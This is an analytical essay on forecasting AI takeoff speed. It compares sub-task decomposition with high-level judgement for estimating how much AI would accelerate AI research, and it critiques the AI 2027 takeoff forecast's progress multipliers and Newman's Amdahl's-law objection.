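# Detailed sub-task decomposition and high-level reasoning in forecasts of AI takeoff

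## What a takeoff forecast estimates and how finely it can be divided

In AI forecasts, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability, and the speed at which it does so. Forecasters define the start and end of this period slightly differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply. They end at an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, and their median estimate for the time between the two was about a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced those calculations. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) restates the group's current definition, in which takeoff runs from the full automation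 of software engineering to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and takes about 1.5 years at full speed.

A forecast of this kind needs two estimates. One is the amount of research between the starting point and the end, which Kokotajlo and Lifland measure as the time human researchers would need without AI help. The other is how many times faster the research goes with AI. If a gap holds four years of human work and AI speeds that work up eightfold, crossing it takes six months. (The speedup grows along the way, so Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate the crossing with a speedup that rises from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.)

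### Why AI research might speed itself up

AI gets better when developers use more computing power, or "compute", or improve the software that turns compute into ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, as an example of progress through compute. Software in this sense includes training algorithms, data, the structure of the model and the tools around it. Software advances can improve efficiency, so that a new model uses less compute to do what an old one did, or capability, so that a new model does something no earlier model could. Gains in capability are much harder to measure.

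Takeoff forecasts concentrate on software because its feedback is quick. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, they estimate, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Automation is already well under way at Anthropic, where AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

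Chan and colleagues list four frictions. Easy discoveries run out, so each further gain takes more effort. Experiments need compute and data, which do not grow with the workforce. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps take time, such as training runs that last three months or more.

They model the first friction with a single number, the returns to research effort, r, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growth in difficulty of the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of the next, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those values after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about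 a year and a half. This forecast relies heavily on r, which combines every activity in the field into one number and leaves out the other three frictions.

### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland express the speed of AI-assisted research as a *progress multiplier*: how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. They hold compute nearly fixed in both cases. In the case without AI help, researchers may still experiment on AI or use it as a source of training data, but AI may not choose, design or run the experiments.

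*Labour uplift*, which is also often called "speedup", is how many times more a researcher or engineer produces with AI than without it. It normally exceeds the progress multiplier because research also depends on compute. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that rule, tripling everyone's output with no extra compute makes research about 1.8 times faster.

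The speed of overall AI progress is another separate quantity, because it includes progress from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, so doubling the pace of software progress alone would make overall progress 1.5 times faster. Someone who answers "three times faster" could mean any of these quantities, so two forecasters can give the same number while expecting different things to happen.

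### One question at three levels of detail

The most direct way to get a progress multiplier is to ask people for one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and to estimate how the overall pace of progress would change. Their answers ranged from about 2 to 20 times faster. This is *high-level reasoning*, which means estimating the whole without dividing it, whether by direct judgement, a survey question about the total, or extending a trend. The resulting figure is a *direct estimate*.

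*Sub-task decomposition* means dividing the quantity into parts, estimating each part and recombining the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, coarsely divide AI research into experiment selection (thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting their results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring them). A forecaster using this division estimates how much faster selection and implementation would each go, then combines the two speedups using a weight for each part and a rule for putting them together. A forecaster who directly estimates how much faster research would go doesn't have to state any of these explicitly.

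A finer division names the activities. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work, and their descriptions yield about a dozen questions of the form "how much faster would this go?":

- high-level planning of research directions, and detailed planning of experiments;
- building prototypes, improving the performance of established systems, and debugging;
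- organising training across many machines, and monitoring the runs;
- analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

The extra detail separates activities that the two-part version groups together. Debugging and organising large training runs both belong to implementation, for example, but Owen's participants expected debugging to be among the easier activities to automate, while the prospects for automating the other were unclear. But the forecaster must now supply ten speedups and ten weights, most of which nobody has measured.

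There is no natural place to stop dividing AI R&D into tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that lists the tasks of about 1,000 American occupations, has more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. That is a better reason for detail than completeness, because splitting a task whose parts all speed up together doesn't improve the forecast.

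The two approaches also overlap. A researcher who answers "ten times" may have considered coding, waiting and meetings in turn, then combined them mentally. Writing the decomposition down adds a record of how they were combined.

### Putting the parts back together

Suppose a laboratory's researchers spend half their time on implementation and half on selection, and AI makes implementation ten times faster but does not speed up selection. Research as a whole could then speed up by a factor of anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on the rule used to combine the two parts.

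Factors should be multiplied when each one scales the whole result. Suppose progress equals the number of experiments times their average value. If AI increases the number of experiments tenfold and leaves their average value unchanged, progress also increases tenfold. If AI also chose experiments that were 1.5 times as valuable, progress would increase fifteenfold. This calculation assumes that the laboratory can always find ten times as many experiments worth running and the compute to run them.

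Contributions that do not depend on one another can be added. If two activities each produced half of all progress by itself, and one became 10 times faster while the other stayed the same, the new pace would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old one. Software progress and progress from larger training runs add up in this way.

One can also add up times instead of contributions. A project that took ten weeks, five on each activity, now takes half a week of implementation and five weeks of selection. Ten weeks have become 5.5, a speedup of 1.8. The general formula is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computer science:

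speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work goes. If p is one half, the overall speedup cannot exceed 2, however large s is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the common argument that Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on takeoff. According to that argument, if AI cannot speed up a task that fills 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's counterexample is an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in implementing them. Implementation takes half the time and stays as slow as ever, yet progress can more than double because researchers learn more from each experiment. I think "ceiling" is the wrong word even apart from that example, because the limit holds only if a unit of progress always requires the same amount of each task. If AI changes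 those amounts, the current split of researchers' time no longer determines the limit.

Between strict addition and strict bottlenecks lies a family of formulas that economists call *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES. Let a be the output of implementation and b the output of selection, each relative to its level before AI, and let β be the share of time that implementation took before AI. Research output Y is then

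Y = [β·a^ρ + (1 − β)·b^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the *Cobb-Douglas* function, Y = a^β · b^(1−β), which gives our laboratory an output of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. At σ = 0 it becomes a strict bottleneck, which economists call Leontief. Output then equals the smaller of a and b, so ten times the code with no more ideas about what to test yields no gain.

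Researchers would not sit still in that situation, of course. They would move hours from implementation to selection. Kwa gives the formula for the case where they divide their time as well as possible, with g for the speedup per hour of implementation:

speedup = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives back Amdahl's law. For the laboratory above, with β = 0.5 and g = 10, the results are:

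| Elasticity σ | Speedup if hours stay as they were | Speedup if researchers move their hours | Limit if implementation takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 3.2 | none |
| unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 10 | none |

The forecaster's estimates for the parts are the same in every row. So a decomposition still relies on high-level judgement, and some of that judgement goes into choosing σ, where a reader may overlook it.

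There is little evidence on σ. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields whose median corresponds to σ = 0.5, though they come from differences between the people on a team, not between machines. With that value, infinite productivity on a third of a research budget raises the rate of progress by a factor of only 2.25. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between compute and labour in AI research with two models and got opposite results. Compute and labour were strong substitutes in their baseline model, but σ was near zero when they accounted for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale.

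The same formula extends to any number of tasks, which can change a forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a continuous range of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 100-fold, because humans still do the last tenth. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, each task gets less of a fixed stock of compute. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single r with two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, and whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller one. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. Separating the returns shows that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, but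 does not remove that uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

### How errors combine

Independent errors partly cancel in a sum. Suppose a project has ten tasks of one week each, and a forecaster's estimate for each is typically off by 30%, sometimes high and sometimes low. The typical error in the total is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95 weeks, which is less than 10% of the ten weeks. The errors cancel less when one task makes up most of the total.

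Amdahl's law adds up times, so it shares this advantage, but at high levels of automation its result is sensitive to small errors in the share of work automated. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the speedup is tenfold, and if it does 95%, the speedup is twentyfold.

Products behave differently because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the factors' errors are independent and equal in size, the spread of the product's logarithm grows with the square root of the number of factors. For example, if each of seven factors is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.9, since the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, and 0.41 × √7 is 1.07, the logarithm of 2.9. Dividing the estimate this way is better than the same forecaster's direct estimate if that would be off by a factor of 5, but worse if it would be off by a factor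 of 2.

Assuming that the errors are independent is generous, because one person usually makes all seven estimates, based on one general view of how powerful AI will be. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the product rises from a factor of 2.9 to about 8.5. A shared bias is worse still, because none of the errors cancel. If each of the seven factors is 20% too high, which may look reasonable for any one of them, the product is 1.2^7, or about 3.6, times its correct value. A sum with the same bias would be only 20% too high.

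A forecast can also be wrong because its list is incomplete. Leaving a task out of a sum of times is the same as assuming it takes no time. Suppose a ten-week project includes two weeks of work that nobody listed and AI does not help with. The forecaster sees eight weeks shrink to two and reports a speedup of 4, but the project went from ten weeks to four, a speedup of 2.5. When a forecast multiplies factors instead, an omitted factor counts as 1, so the result is too high if the forecaster forgot an obstacle and too low if they forgot a benefit. Epoch AI expects that its own list of more than sixty tasks is missing some.

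A finer list of factors is less likely to leave something out, but its factors are more likely to overlap, which leads to double counting. Kokotajlo and Lifland's breakdown, for example, lists "smaller experiments" and "less wasted compute" as separate factors, though both are ways of getting more research out of the same chips. If two such factors of 1.5 describe the same saving, multiplying them gives 2.25 instead of the correct 1.5.

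### What detail might gain and what it might cost

The best argument for dividing a takeoff forecast into parts is that people know things about the parts that they do not know about the whole. An engineer with no opinion on how fast AI research will move in 2028 can say how long debugging took last month. If decomposition works for this reason, it should help most when someone has already done or measured the parts, and little when the parts are as hypothetical as the whole.

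Writing out the parts of a forecast also makes its assumptions easier to see. Epoch AI worries that trend forecasts extend whatever is easy to measure, and hopes that a task list will show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. When a forecast built from parts fails, its author can look for the wrong estimate and replace it, whereas a failed direct estimate doesn't show where the mistake was. But a forecast that is easier to inspect and correct can still be less accurate than a guess.

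Detailed decomposition asks researchers unfamiliar questions. Few have considered how much faster their field would move if nobody made subtle mistakes in experiment design, and an answer given on the spot may carry less information than an overall view they have held for years. The tasks may also change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that heavier use of AI could shift human work towards checking experiments, and Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research. Errors can also compound when estimates are multiplied. In the Forethought interviews, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, researchers' direct answers averaged about 5, while the product of their answers for separate factors averaged about 14. Shared bias or double counting would produce such a gap, but the gap cannot by itself show which number is nearer the truth.

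The last worry is that detail creates false precision. A simulation with twenty inputs produces a smooth distribution with a 90% interval, but the interval covers only errors that the model allows for, which excludes a missing task or the wrong value of σ. If detail does create false precision, outcomes should fall outside the stated ranges of detailed forecasts more often than those of direct forecasts.

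These are all hypotheses, and takeoff forecasting has had few chances to test them. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against and independent validation of its influential models. The usable evidence comes from forecasts that estimated the same quantity in several ways, the few forecasts whose dates have passed, and laboratory experiments on questions with known answers.

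## AI 2027: the speedup from AI researchers estimated in three ways

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. One of the main inputs to Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is the progress multiplier of an AI that can do all of AI research, meaning how many times faster AI progress would be with that AI. They estimated it in three ways. Multiplying a list of separate factors gave 417. Two estimates that relied mainly on surveys gave 26 and 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25.

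### The milestones and the time between them

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into the periods between four milestones. A company has a *superhuman coder* if 5% of its compute could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all of the best researcher's work, including choosing experiments. A *superintelligent AI researcher* surpasses the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median one. *Artificial superintelligence* has the same kind of lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

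The human-only times in the table assume a fixed supply of chips. The figures are medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
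| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The 4 years in the first row come from averaging over four alternative cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which would use no more compute than the coder's did and take humans about 2 years to build. They give a 30% chance that the new training would need much more compute, and another 30% that the obstacle is scientific and requires new methods. They guess about 5 years for each of these last two cases. Because the estimate is an average, a mistake about one case affects the total only in proportion to that case's probability, whereas a mistake in one of several multiplied factors carries over to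 the product in full.

The longer times assume diminishing returns, in that each doubling of all the research effort so far makes AI better at research by the same proportion. Suppose the field has put in 10 years of effort, measured at its 2025 pace, when AI matches the company's median researcher, and needs 5 more to match the best. Total effort then grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent one is twice as large as the gap between the median and the best, so effort must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years at the 2025 pace. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years, about three times as long.

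To get calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially across each gap. If it rises with the amount of work done, a gap of W human-only years takes

T = W × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at its two ends. The medians fit this formula well. Including the 15% chance of zero lowers the first human-only median to 3.4 years, and the three gaps then take 0.34, 0.30 and 0.16 years. That makes about nine and a half months for nearly 120 years of human work. (Their full simulation has a median of about a year, because medians of uncertain quantities do not simply add up.)

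The estimate of 25 matters because the later multipliers build on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25, of which 3.25 came from experiment selection alone. Two steps of 3.25 multiply to about 10, which raises 25 to 250 for the superintelligent researcher, and a further factor of 8 gives 2,000. If 417 replaced 25 and these ratios stayed the same, the whole takeoff would shrink from nine and a half months to about nine weeks.

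The simulation treats the multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 as known, so the spread of the forecast dates doesn't reflect any uncertainty about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this uncertainty among the things they had no time to model.

### The superhuman coder as a product of five factors

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall speedup, they list the ways a laboratory could use such fast coding to learn more with the same chips.

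| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 3.4 to 10 | 5.8 |

(The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is the natural centre for numbers that will be multiplied.)

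Flexible prioritization, the largest factor, means concentrating compute on the company's best project, which becomes more worthwhile as coding gets faster. Suppose the most important team normally gets 20% of the company's compute. Giving it all of the compute today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and might go five times faster. Faster coding would also make it worthwhile to redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale. Less waste means checking every experiment for bugs before it starts, watching it as it runs and stopping it once the answer is clear. Fancier experiments test more variables at once. The last factor is a penalty, because copies of one AI share blind spots that a varied group of engineers would not all have.

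The published interval of 3.4 to 10 comes from treating each factor's range as a 90% interval and assuming the errors are independent. The product could be as low as 1.9 if all five factors were at the bottom of their ranges, and as high as 18 if all were at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their real uncertainty is larger than the published interval.

AI 2027 then considers what the list leaves out. A superhuman coder could also build better training environments and would help somewhat with choosing experiments. But there might be unforeseen bottlenecks, and human thinking time might become a constraint sooner than expected. AI 2027 also notes that an extension of the same model gives an "implausibly high" multiplier for the superhuman researcher. It settles on 5 and calls this a guess.

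The five factors may contain little more information than a single number would. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and becomes 100 times faster, Kwa's formula from the previous section gives a speedup of 3.3 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 10 for an elasticity of 1. This range is almost exactly the published interval, so under these assumptions, a forecaster who knew only that the elasticity was between 0.5 and 1 would have reached nearly the same estimate.

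### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

For the *factor list*, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the coder's multiplier and added factors for everything a superhuman researcher would contribute beyond what the coder does. Two of the new factors concern *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
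|---|---|---|
| Multiplier already reached with the coder | 5 | 5 |
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Debugging experiment designs, stopping early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |

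The midpoints multiply to about 370. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. The difference is probably due to rounding, since using the coder's unrounded 5.8 instead of 5 would give about 430. Their only comment on the result is that it "feels too high".

The *survey chain* begins with a simpler situation and changes it step by step. First, every researcher becomes a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. Relative to their own speed, these copies have only a thirtieth of the compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had said how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more heavily on compute. Extrapolating from a tenth to a thirtieth, they got 22%, and 22% of a thirtyfold speedup is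 about 7. (The formula they give for this step actually yields 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

The next step gives the company 30 times as many workers. AI 2027 estimates by brainstorming that this would help by a factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. The step after that makes everyone as good as the company's best researcher. The survey of eight friends gave 6.25 for this, but that answer compared a company of the best researchers with a company of median ones. A real company lies somewhere between the two, so AI 2027 takes the square root, 2.5. The final step accounts for the loss of diversity, with a factor "wildly guess[ed]" to be between roughly a quarter and 0.95. The product is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

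For the *interview estimate*, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the Forethought interviews about having 30 fast copies of every colleague. The answers centred on a speedup of 5 in overall AI progress. They doubled this to get the speedup of software progress alone, since software accounts for about half of overall progress, and multiplied by 2.5 to raise everyone to the level of the best. The result was 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

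All three estimates are products of several numbers, so comparing them is an imperfect test of breaking a question into parts against answering it whole. The factor list has eight numbers, none from a survey. The survey chain has four, two of which start from survey answers. The interview estimate has three, and the largest is a direct answer about the overall pace of progress.

### Why the factor list came out so much higher

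Each of the seven new factors would only have to be about 50% too high to explain the gap between 25 and 417, because 417 is about 17 times 25, and 1.5 to the seventh power is also about 17.

But the bias can't have been quite so uniform. The midpoint for fancier experiments is 1.28, and if that were 50% too high, they would slow research down. Dividing each of the coder's five factors by 1.5 would mean that the superhuman coder slows research down too, since 5.8 divided by 1.5⁵ is less than 1.

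Double counting is a more likely explanation for the discrepancy. Four of the seven new factors (prioritization, smaller experiments, fancier experiments, and debugging with early stopping) repeat headings from the coder's list, and the coder's multiplier of 5 already includes those gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland meant the new entries as additional savings. If the repeated entries added nothing, the estimate would be 5 × 0.55 × 4 × 2.74, or about 30. Removing them completely would go too far, since a better researcher can surely see ways to shrink an experiment that a better coder can't. Still, the repeated entries together multiply the estimate by 12, which accounts for most of the discrepancy.

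Grouping the factors by what they describe shows where the factor list and the survey chain disagree:

| What changes | Factor list | Survey chain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work with the same compute | 61 | 7 |
| Many more researchers | 4 | 3 |
| Every researcher as good as the best | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Less diversity | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Product | about 370 | about 26 |

The grouping is rough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's examples of what extra researchers would do include watching experiments and stopping them early, which the factor list puts under another heading. But the two methods give nearly the same result in three of the four rows. Almost all the disagreement is about how much more a laboratory could learn from a fixed stock of chips if thinking and coding took hardly any time.

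The survey chain has a modest advantage on that question, since researchers have worked with more and less compute, while nobody has worked in a laboratory where code is instant and free. The advantage is limited because the figure of 7 depends on six people's answers and on Kokotajlo and Lifland's decision to lower the poll's 60% to 40%. If they had kept 60%, the figure would have been 14 and the final result about 52. The respondents were also presumably thinking of their present methods with less compute. A laboratory with unlimited labour would change its methods, and the coder's factors are an attempt to describe how. If those changes are large, 7 is too low.

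### How independent the two lower estimates are

Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the survey chain and the interview estimate more than the factor list, and remarked that the two "surprisingly converged". This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because both use a factor of 2.5 that comes from the same eight people and the same decision to take a square root. If the right value were 1.5, both results would fall to about 15 and agree just as well.

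Without the shared factor, both methods give about 10, but only the survey chain includes a penalty for lost diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of all their colleagues, so their scenario kept the diversity of the existing staff. Replacing those copies with copies of the best researcher should reduce diversity by the same amount in both methods. With the shared factor included, the survey chain gives 26 and the interview estimate gives 12 if the penalty is applied to both, or 52 and 24 if it is applied to neither.

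Both methods can be compared directly for 30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed, where the survey chain gives 7 × 3 = 21 and the interview estimate gives 5 × 2 = 10. The methods differ by a factor of two on the same question, and an adjustment made in only one of them happens to close the gap. A factor of two is still good agreement for a quantity this uncertain, and both estimates are much further from 417. But the difference matters for the forecast, because with 12 in place of 25, the formula above gives a takeoff of about 17 months instead of nine and a half.

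The interview estimate would also have been higher, at 14 × 2 × 2.5 = 70, if it had started from the product of the interviewees' answers for separate factors instead of their direct answers.

### Rejecting a result because it feels too high

There are reasonable arguments for discarding the 417. If plausible inputs lead to an implausible output, at least one of the inputs is probably wrong, and someone who has watched AI research for years may be better at judging the output than the inputs. The 417 also conflicted with the two other estimates, both of which drew on answers from people who work in the field.

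Kokotajlo and Lifland used this feeling poorly. They did not go back to find out which factor was wrong, although they could have found the repeated headings, and they gave the factor list no weight at all. The geometric mean of the three estimates is about 64, which by the formula above would mean a takeoff of about five months. Weighting each estimate by its stated precision would raise the answer further, to about 73, because the factor list has the narrowest interval. Its top is 15 times its bottom, compared with 17 times for the survey chain and 22 times for the interview estimate. The method they trusted least had the smallest stated uncertainty, which is a clear case of false precision and a reason to distrust the interval as well as the central figure. For the list to give 25, all eight entries would have to be near the bottom of their ranges, since the product with all of them at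 the bottom is 17.

A forecaster learns nothing from a calculation if he keeps it only when it agrees with his expectations. The coder's multiplier raises this problem. It came from the same kind of list as the researcher's, with several of the same headings, and Kokotajlo and Lifland knew that extending the list led to an implausible result. Yet they cut the coder's figure by only 14%, from 5.8 to 5, while cutting the researcher's by 94%, from 417 to 25.

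The different treatment is defensible. The coder's list has fewer factors, narrower ranges and no entries for research taste, and it counts each heading only once, so the double counting between the two lists doesn't affect it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had no second estimate for the coder, such as a survey, to compare with the product of these factors, so they had no way to discover a similar error. If the true multiplier for the coder were 2, the median time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would be about seven months instead of four.

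Some outside forecasts suggest lower multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher. Three of them gave a median of 11.5 years for the human-only time and one year for the calendar time, which suggests an average speedup of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own medians, 19 years and 0.3 years, imply about 64. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, and three people are very few. But FutureSearch also cautioned that experiments lasting weeks or months may slow automated research more than people expect.

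In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they think is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. The disclaimer fairly describes how they arrived at 25. When the AI Futures Project released the model that replaced this one that same month, Kokotajlo noticed that its timelines clashed with his intuitions, and he mostly went with the model's timelines.

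### Newman's objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, called the forecast thorough and forthright but did not accept it as strong evidence for any particular date. He objected that it chains many guesses together, so confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any single step. His example was the estimate of 95 years before artificial superintelligence. It depends on a guess that this gap has two parts and on guesses about the size of each, all measured in units of an earlier gap that was also a guess.

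Newman objected more specifically to the multipliers. AI research also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and he expected the list to grow as models became more complex. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Speedups of 250 or 2,000 are possible only if almost everything speeds up, and in his experience Amdahl's law often begins to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

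Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this kind of argument with their example of an AI that is brilliant only at choosing experiments. They argue that if experiments become N times as valuable, progress becomes N times as fast, whatever happens in the rest of the process. Newman answered that this treats progress as the product of two things, whereas real research involves many different activities, and better choices in one will not make up for every delay in the others. He also thought that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire long after it could implement them, too late to offset delays in the early stages.

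He gave a numerical example of this in the discussion below his article. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones exclude this situation by definition. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Even if it were only as good as a human at the last 10 activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. Any remaining limit would have to come from compute. But Greenblatt thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected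 a somewhat slower takeoff.

Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he explained that he had read "AI researcher" as a job title, whereas *AI 2027* used the term to cover all the work that researchers and engineers do to improve a company's models. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. His doubts shifted to how long reaching the milestones would take, and to whether any AI could get so much more out of limited compute and data. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be at fault.

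The gap between 417 and 26 comes from the same question about compute. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about 10 times as well as the median one, so an AI two such steps above the best employee would use it 100 times as well as that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey put the step at 3.25 for experiment selection, and two steps of that size multiply to about 10. Both calculations assume that a pattern among humans continues beyond the human range, and the difference in step size changes the result about tenfold.

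In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speedups by comparing whole companies, without listing research tasks. They argue that if a company with far fewer and slower researchers would make much less progress on the same compute, then a company with far more and faster ones should make much more. This assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which may not be true. For example, if labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 50 times slower, while increasing it a hundredfold makes research only about twice as fast.

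Newman wanted somebody to list every activity that goes into making a new model. Lifland had tried something like it early in the work on AI 2027, and said it had not felt like "a great use of time compared to thinking at a higher level", though he allowed that he might have done it poorly. He expects AI to acquire the various research skills at about the same time, and considers research taste the key skill and a fairly general one. If so, a longer list would add little. Epoch AI splits tasks only when their parts would be automated at different times, for the same reason. Lifland's view is easiest to defend for the multiplier of 25, because a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no skill weak enough to hold it back. It is harder to defend for the 4 years that humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, because that time depends on whichever skill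 comes last, and the forecast doesn't list the skills.

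## Interviews with AI researchers about the parts of their work

In 2024 Owen asked eight AI researchers which of the skills used in their work AI would acquire first. In the Forethought interviews, held the same year, five people estimated both the overall speedup and the gains from particular improvements, which allows a small comparison between high-level and decomposed estimates.

### Owen's interviews

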